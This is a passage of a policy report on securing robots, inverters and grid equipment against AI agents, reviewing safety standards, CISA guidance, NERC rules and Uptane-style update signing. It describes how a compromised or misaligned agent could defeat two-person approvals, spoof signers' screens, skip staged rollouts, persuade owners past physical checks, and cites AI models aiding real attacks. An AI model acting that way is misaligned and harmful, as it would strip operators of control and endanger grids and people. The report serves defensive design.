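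Safety engineers also often treat stopping as the safe response, which an intruder can exploit by making a factory's robots stop repeatedly. Safety and security also conflict over updates, because a manufacturer has reason to leave a robot's safety software unchanged once it is certified, while good security depends on frequent patches.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as they affect safety. It was the first full revision since 2011. An intruder who could make a robot arm hit someone is therefore relevant to the standard, but one who only copied its camera images is not. The standard does not cover household machines. It is voluntary, though manufacturers commonly use it to show that they meet legal requirements.

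Humanoids do not fit the standard well because they have to balance actively and may fall on somebody when their power is cut, whereas a robot arm on a fixed base normally stays in place. In 2025 ISO began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that balance actively. It also covers industrial use, so a Unitree G1 in somebody's home would need other rules.

The EU's Machinery Regulation becomes binding on January 20, 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It will require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, and machines to record changes to their safety software. Household appliances are largely exempt.

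The words "third parties" fit an outsider who hijacks a robot's AI model, but they fit less well if the manufacturer's own agent is misaligned, since nobody outside the company has attacked anything. Another provision might help. It bars machines with "self-evolving" behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, whatever the cause. But it is unclear whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its model stopped learning before the manufacturer sold it.

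### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary and meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers AI agents as well as simpler machine learning, such as models that predict when a generator will need maintenance.

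The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved in the decision. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions. Humans remain responsible for physical safety in every case.

If an AI system fails or its performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if staff still know how to run the plant, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to do so. The agencies recommend training operators to check AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

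The advice on network access would limit a compromised agent in particular. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back in. An agent that only receives data can't send a command to a turbine. Logs should also identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell which actions it took.

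The guidance advises buyers to ask suppliers where their products use AI, whether it can run without the supplier's cloud, and how to switch it off. This matters because suppliers can add AI after a sale. Sigenergy, for example, announced SigenAgent as a software upgrade for equipment that customers already owned. But few homeowners could negotiate such terms with a battery manufacturer, and the guidance gives them no bargaining power.

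The agencies treat AI mainly as something that can make mistakes or be attacked. Their table of risks includes prompt injection, false output and models that become less accurate over time. It doesn't list an AI that pursues its own aims, though many of the recommended limits would also restrict such an AI.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, published in May 2026 by CISA and agencies from four other countries (CISA, 2026), comes closer to that problem. It applies to agents in general and covers risks from their own behaviour as well as outside threats, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*. It recommends starting agents on lower-risk tasks and expanding their use gradually, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. A manufacturer following this advice would not begin by giving an agent control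 of its whole fleet.

### Are skilled attackers still few?

The IEC 62443 levels rank attackers on skill, resources and motivation together. This made sense when knowledge of industrial systems was rare and expensive. With AI, the three no longer have to match, as in Monterrey, where Claude made up for the attacker's apparent lack of industrial knowledge. An attacker with level 2 resources could have some level 3 skills.

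Cost is also becoming less of a barrier. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the Zero Energy network cost $168, though the network had no active defenders. Expertise is still an obstacle, especially on industrial networks, but a company should not count on that lasting for the 15 years or more that its equipment may be in service.

Motivation is even harder to rank. An attacker needs little reason to try an attack that takes few resources, so a small solar farm might be a target even if its owner reasonably thinks no skilled group would bother. A misaligned agent might have no recognisable motive.

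ISASecure, the certification programme for IEC 62443, acknowledges that attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have increased significantly. The standard's security levels can still be useful, because each is a list of technical requirements, and a device that rejects unsigned firmware does so no matter who sends it. This suggests that companies should choose a level mainly by how much harm a system could do, and give less weight to who might attack it. IEC 62443 already allows this, because each company sets its own targets.

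### Do attacks on many sites need many people?

NERC's low-impact tier made sense partly because one small site matters little and attacking many takes a lot of work. FERC has largely stopped relying on that difficulty, since it approved CIP-003-11 specifically to counter coordinated attacks. FERC did not mention attackers who use AI agents in its order, but agents that work in parallel make coordinated attacks more plausible.

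Seventy-five plants of 20 megawatts have a combined capacity of 1,500 megawatts, the threshold at which a single plant's systems are classed as medium impact. If breaking into each plant cost as much as a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, breaking into all 75 would cost $12,600. Real plants differ from that network and from one another, so this figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that the labour cost of an attack would no longer protect a group of small plants on its own.

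Regulators could respond by grouping plants that share a supplier, an installer or a remote access service, because one break-in may affect all of them. Power companies did not rank such risks highly in NERC's 2025 industry survey. Attacks on Category 2 plants came 15th, attacks on aggregators' control systems 17th and unregistered outside operators 21st, according to slides from Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas. The survey predated the Zero Energy results by more than a year.

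### Is a logged-in insider always a person?

NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes intentional insider threats as "maliciously motivated employees" who misuse their access. The survey mentions AI only as a target of training-data tampering. Neither description covers an AI agent that already works for a power company and turns against it.

NERC's glossary defines interactive remote access as access that a person starts, and excludes automatic communication between systems. A rule requiring multi-factor authentication for all such access might not cover an agent that logs in through a software account. Even if it did, the agent would pass the check because its access is legitimate.

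For medium- and high-impact systems, the CIP standards also require background checks and security training for people with access. Neither has an obvious equivalent for a model. An agent has no criminal record for an investigator to examine, and it may not fear prison or dismissal as employees usually do. Its developer may also replace the underlying model between logins.

Rules that require two people to approve an action also need rethinking. At level 4, IEC 62443 calls for the ability to require two approvals for actions that could seriously affect an industrial process. If a company let two agents running on the same model give those approvals, a single hidden instruction or learned aim could affect both. This risk is an inference, since no standard covered here deals with it, but requiring at least one approval to come from a person would address it.

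### Can buyers vet a supplier once?

A security assessment done before purchase can soon become outdated, because updates can change both the device and the cloud service it relies on. A UL 2941 certificate has the same weakness if the manufacturer later changes the software that the laboratory tested.

AI makes a one-time assessment even less reliable, because a manufacturer could replace the model that answers support requests or writes code without changing the contract or anything else the customer can see. The agent's skills and its resistance to hidden instructions might be different afterward. CISA's guidance partly addresses this by asking suppliers to tell customers if they find signs that an AI system could take inappropriate action.

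The Cyber Resilience Act goes further than most rules because it requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period and to reassess a product after a substantial modification. Adding an agent that can control a device could reasonably count as a substantial modification, but regulators may not agree.

### Controls that work against any attacker

A control is more dependable if it works regardless of who is on the other end of the connection or why. None of the standards compares controls in this way, so the assessments below are inferences from how the controls work.

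| Control | Effect on a compromised agent |
|---|---|
| Background checks, training and the threat of punishment | Little or none |
| Multi-factor authentication | Can stop an agent with a stolen password, but not one using its own account |
| Code signing | Stops firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, but not bad code that it signs by mistake |
| Detection of malicious traffic | Helps if somebody responds in time, though an authorised agent's commands may look normal |
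| One-way data flow out of the plant | Prevents the agent from sending commands, but not from giving bad advice |
| Limits in the device that no remote party can change | The same as for a human attacker |
| A cap on how many devices one account can command in an hour | The same as for a human attacker |
| Local or manual operation without the AI | Limits the harm if staff can still run the equipment |

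The controls that do not depend on the attacker also have the most obvious drawbacks, since fixed limits and caps obstruct legitimate changes too. A manufacturer could make a cap less obstructive by letting two senior employees lift it in an emergency.

Neither NERC's standards nor the Cyber Resilience Act limits how many devices one account may command at once. A manufacturer could probably comply fully with the Act and still let a single agent control every inverter it has sold.

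## Update systems designed to survive a stolen key

A manufacturer that signs all its firmware with one key can lose control of its whole fleet if somebody steals that key. The Update Framework, a public specification for software updates, and Uptane, its version for vehicles, divide signing authority among several keys so that a thief who steals one can do little. Neither design stops bad code that the manufacturer itself approves or covers ordinary remote commands. A fleet therefore also needs staged releases and limits that firmware cannot override.

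*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2008 break-in at the American software company Red Hat. An intruder got into a system that Red Hat used to sign its programs and used its key to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe because copying it required physical access to special hardware. But customers' computers would have accepted the malicious files, and Red Hat had no secure way to make those computers stop trusting the key.

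Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to stealing the key. An AI agent with access to a signing system would therefore not need to steal the key to pose the same threat.

### Four signing roles

The Update Framework gives separate keys to four roles:

- Root keys sign the list of keys that a device should trust for every role, including the root role.
- Targets keys sign the list of available firmware files, with the size of each file and a fingerprint calculated from its contents.
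- Snapshot keys sign a record of which lists are current, so that nobody can combine lists from different dates.
- Timestamp keys sign a short, frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the latest.

A device looking for an update checks these records in turn and downloads the firmware only if they all pass. Each role can require several signatures. Uptane's deployment advice suggests five of eight administrators for the root role and three of four keys for the targets role.

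The manufacturer keeps the root keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The timestamp key has to stay online because an automated process uses it constantly, so the design gives it very little authority.

Every record has an expiry date and a version number. A device rejects any record older than the one it already has, which stops an intruder from bringing back firmware with known flaws. The expiry date prevents a freeze attack, in which an intruder keeps sending the same old records to hide a security update. The intruder can still block the update, but the device will detect a problem when the records expire.

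To replace a stolen key, the manufacturer issues a new root list. Devices accept the list only if it is signed with enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. The manufacturer can therefore remove a thief's key remotely, as long as the thief has fewer root keys than are needed to approve a new list.

The table assumes that the thief can also intercept the device's requests for updates. Its last row concerns the second server that Uptane adds.

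| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | What the thief still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until another record expires | Install malicious firmware or mix versions |
| Snapshot | Nothing without other keys | Install malicious firmware, hide updates or mix versions |
| Targets | Nothing without the timestamp and snapshot keys | The same |
| One root key, if the rule requires five | Nothing | Replace any other key |
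| Enough root keys to meet the rule | Everything | Nothing |
| All the online keys of Uptane's second server | Choose among genuine firmware files | Install new malicious firmware on parts that check both servers |

The targets keys need more protection than the table suggests. Samuel and colleagues point out that the timestamp and snapshot keys may do little to stop an attacker, because some organisations automate signing with both and store them less securely.

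### Uptane's second server

A car contains many small computers, made by different suppliers, that control parts such as the brakes. Uptane uses two servers to update these computers. The image repository holds the firmware, which people approve with offline keys, typically every few weeks. The director is an automated server that looks up each vehicle and signs instructions about which firmware each computer should install. A computer that does the full check installs a file only if the records from both servers match.

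A manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to manage its fleet could let the agent run the director while people kept the keys to the image repository. If an outsider hijacked the agent, the agent could choose among approved files but could not create new firmware. A release counter, which only the offline keys can change, would also prevent it from choosing an outdated version.

The agent could still do some harm by installing genuine files that do not work together, or by telling every device to update at once. An inverter normally stops producing power while it restarts, so a million simultaneous updates at midday could disturb the grid even if the firmware had no flaws. A random delay built into each inverter would spread out the restarts.

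Some parts are too simple to check records from both servers, so Uptane lets them check only the director's. It warns that an attacker with the director's key could make these parts install malicious software. An inverter manufacturer that made the same exception for a cheap communication module would lose much of the protection against a stolen key.

Uptane assumes that an attacker controls one of the two servers but not both. It also doesn't cover malicious code inside an approved file or attacks on the systems where developers build the firmware. A compromised coding agent could therefore get malicious code past both servers if its reviewers missed it. Neither design would have stopped the intruder who disabled Viasat's modems with legitimate management commands. A manufacturer could reduce that risk by sending dangerous settings, such as grid voltage limits, as signed files that go through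 the same checks as firmware.

### Two signatures out of three

Suppose a manufacturer has three signing keys and devices require signatures from any two. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each key, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least two is:

- exactly two keys: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%
- all three keys: 0.05³ = 0.0125%
- total: 0.725%

That is about one seventh of the risk with a single key. Under a five-of-eight rule, the chance falls to about 0.0015%. The 5% is illustrative, since Samuel and colleagues note that the real probability of theft is hard to determine.

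The calculation fails if one cause can affect several keys. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a compromised agent can reach every signer's computer and use all the keys. The total risk becomes 1% + 99% × 0.725%, or about 1.72%, more than twice the original 0.725%. A five-of-eight rule would lower it only to about 1%, because adding signers does not help against an agent that can reach all their computers.

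Keeping each key in a separate device that a person has to touch would help, but an agent that controlled a signer's screen could display one file and submit another for signing. Signers should therefore compare the file's fingerprint on equipment the agent cannot reach. Uptane suggests a similar check for firmware from a supplier, with the two companies comparing fingerprints on a video call. A matching fingerprint proves only that everyone has the same file, so at least one signer also needs to test or review the code independently.

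### Staged release and delayed effects

Uptane advises manufacturers to test each update on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest. A staged release then sends the update to only some customers' devices at first. In a fleet of one million, a first stage of 1% limits a bad update to 10,000 devices if someone notices the problem before the next stage.

Suppose the manufacturer releases an update to 1% of its inverters on day 0, to 10% on day 2 and to all of them on day 7. Each inverter can produce 10 kilowatts.

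| Problem noticed | Inverters with the bad update | Their maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 gigawatts |
| Day 4 | 100,000 | 1 gigawatt |
| Day 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 gigawatts |

The first two stages stay below Europe's 3-gigawatt reserve. But the Iberian blackout began with smaller losses, so the manufacturer should also spread each stage across several areas.

Longer stages give accidental faults more time to appear, but rare faults can still go unnoticed. If a fault affects one inverter in 10,000, the chance that it affects none of the first 10,000 to be updated is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

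Malicious code is harder to catch because its author can make it wait. If the firmware behaves normally until a date three months away, all one million inverters will have it by then, and the 1% stage will not have protected any of them. Testers can move a device's clock forward, but the code might wait for some other event. The manufacturer could also keep 30% of the fleet on the previous version for several months. That would keep the new code off 300,000 inverters, but they would also miss any security fixes in the update, and the other 700,000 could still remove up to 7 gigawatts at once.

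In a system like Uptane, the director would naturally control the rollout stages, so an agent running the director could skip them. A safer design would require people to approve each new stage by signing with offline keys.

### Protection, detection and recovery on the device

Signing rules do little for a device that has already accepted bad firmware. NIST's draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) says the device itself should protect its firmware and essential settings, detect corruption, and recover from it. The final version, which NIST announced in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), has the same three aims. NIST wrote the guidelines for personal computers, servers and network equipment, but the draft says they should apply broadly to other systems.

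The draft requires the device to check a signature before it completes an update. The device may skip this check only for a local update by someone physically present, who might press a dedicated button. A remote console does not count as physical presence, and neither does any signal that malicious software could imitate. An AI agent could not press the button itself, but it might persuade the owner to press it.

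A device can keep a backup of its firmware in separate storage and restore it automatically, which Regenscheid notes could speed up recovery from a mass attack. A protected backup might have restored the Polish controllers that kept restarting. The guidelines cover essential settings as well as firmware, which matters because Viasat's modems failed after losing data other than firmware.

If a device automatically restores a backup that has the flaw the attacker used, it may go through repeated attacks and recoveries. Restoring the firmware can also destroy evidence, as resetting the controllers did at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. The draft therefore recommends keeping a copy of the corrupted version where practical.

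### Limits that firmware cannot override

A hardware cut-off works independently of the firmware. A fuse melts when too much current flows through it, and an emergency stop wired directly into a robot's motor supply works even if an intruder controls the robot's computer. By contrast, the Go2's language model could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance because that was a software function.

Cut-offs protect people and equipment near the machine much better than they protect the grid. They can switch off an overheating battery, but they cannot keep an inverter running after an intruder has commanded it to stop. They also work poorly for humanoid robots, which may fall when they lose power.

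Local manual control helps when a machine has stopped and its owner needs it. The Deye owner in Costa Rica said he had to wait 16 days for an unlock code. A physical switch that made the inverter run on safe stored settings, without contacting the cloud, could have restored his power. To work after an attack on the firmware, the switch would have to start a protected backup copy of the firmware or a separate controller.

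A grid operator could also install a gateway, a device at the site that passes on only a short list of commands. It might let the manufacturer read data and reduce output gradually, but block a sudden shutdown or a change to the voltage settings. When Enercon lost contact with its wind turbines in 2022, it said grid operators could still control them through separate links.

A gateway, like a firewall, cannot control an inverter that has its own cellular radio. Attackers can also target gateways, as they did the grid operators' controllers at the Polish wind and solar farms. An inverter should be able to keep generating without its gateway, as those farms did without the controllers.

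### Use by inverter and robot manufacturers

Software projects and vehicle companies have been the main users of these designs. Fuchsia's *Software Update System* describes how the Google operating system uses a modified version of The Update Framework. The Uptane project lists several open-source projects that implement all or part of its standard, along with commercial products from HERE Technologies and Airbiquity. It also says its design could work for other connected devices, which would include inverters.

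Unitree's robots, an APsystems microinverter and some of the Polish farms' controllers would all accept altered firmware. Researchers tend to publish the failures they find, so these public cases don't show what is typical or how many manufacturers use these frameworks. They do suggest that some manufacturers should introduce ordinary code signing before attempting anything as elaborate as Uptane.

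### Slower patches, higher prices and less convenience

In the seven-day schedule above, 900,000 inverters wait a week for each update. That is a serious delay if the update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. Releasing the first stage can even help attackers, who, Uptane notes, may compare the old and new firmware to work out what the manufacturer fixed. A manufacturer could shorten the stages in an emergency if more people than usual approved it. Repairs to the vendor cloud would not have to wait, so Sungrow could still have fixed its login fault within a day.

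Uptane gives no price for adopting its system. It says the cost would be minimal for a company that included the system from the start, but adding it to an existing update system could take substantial effort. To save money, companies may be tempted to neglect regular key replacement, which Uptane describes as one of the most important protections. Backup firmware also needs extra storage, which slightly raises the price of every device.

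Undoing a faulty update also takes longer. FCA US repaired its stranded Jeeps by rolling back the firmware. Under Uptane's recommended settings, someone would first have to use the offline keys to reapprove the old version under a higher release number.

After a key is stolen, every device may still need to be serviced in person. Uptane recommends a manual update and inspection after most serious key thefts, usually at a dealership, because a manufacturer cannot be sure that a compromised part will accept a remote repair. Car owners can drive to a dealership, but an inverter manufacturer would have to send technicians to people's homes.

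Expiry dates create a different risk for equipment that lasts 15 years or more. If a manufacturer went out of business and nobody renewed its signed records, its inverters would keep running but reject all updates. Regulators or large buyers could require manufacturers to arrange for another organisation to take over the root keys, which it would have to protect as carefully as the manufacturer did.
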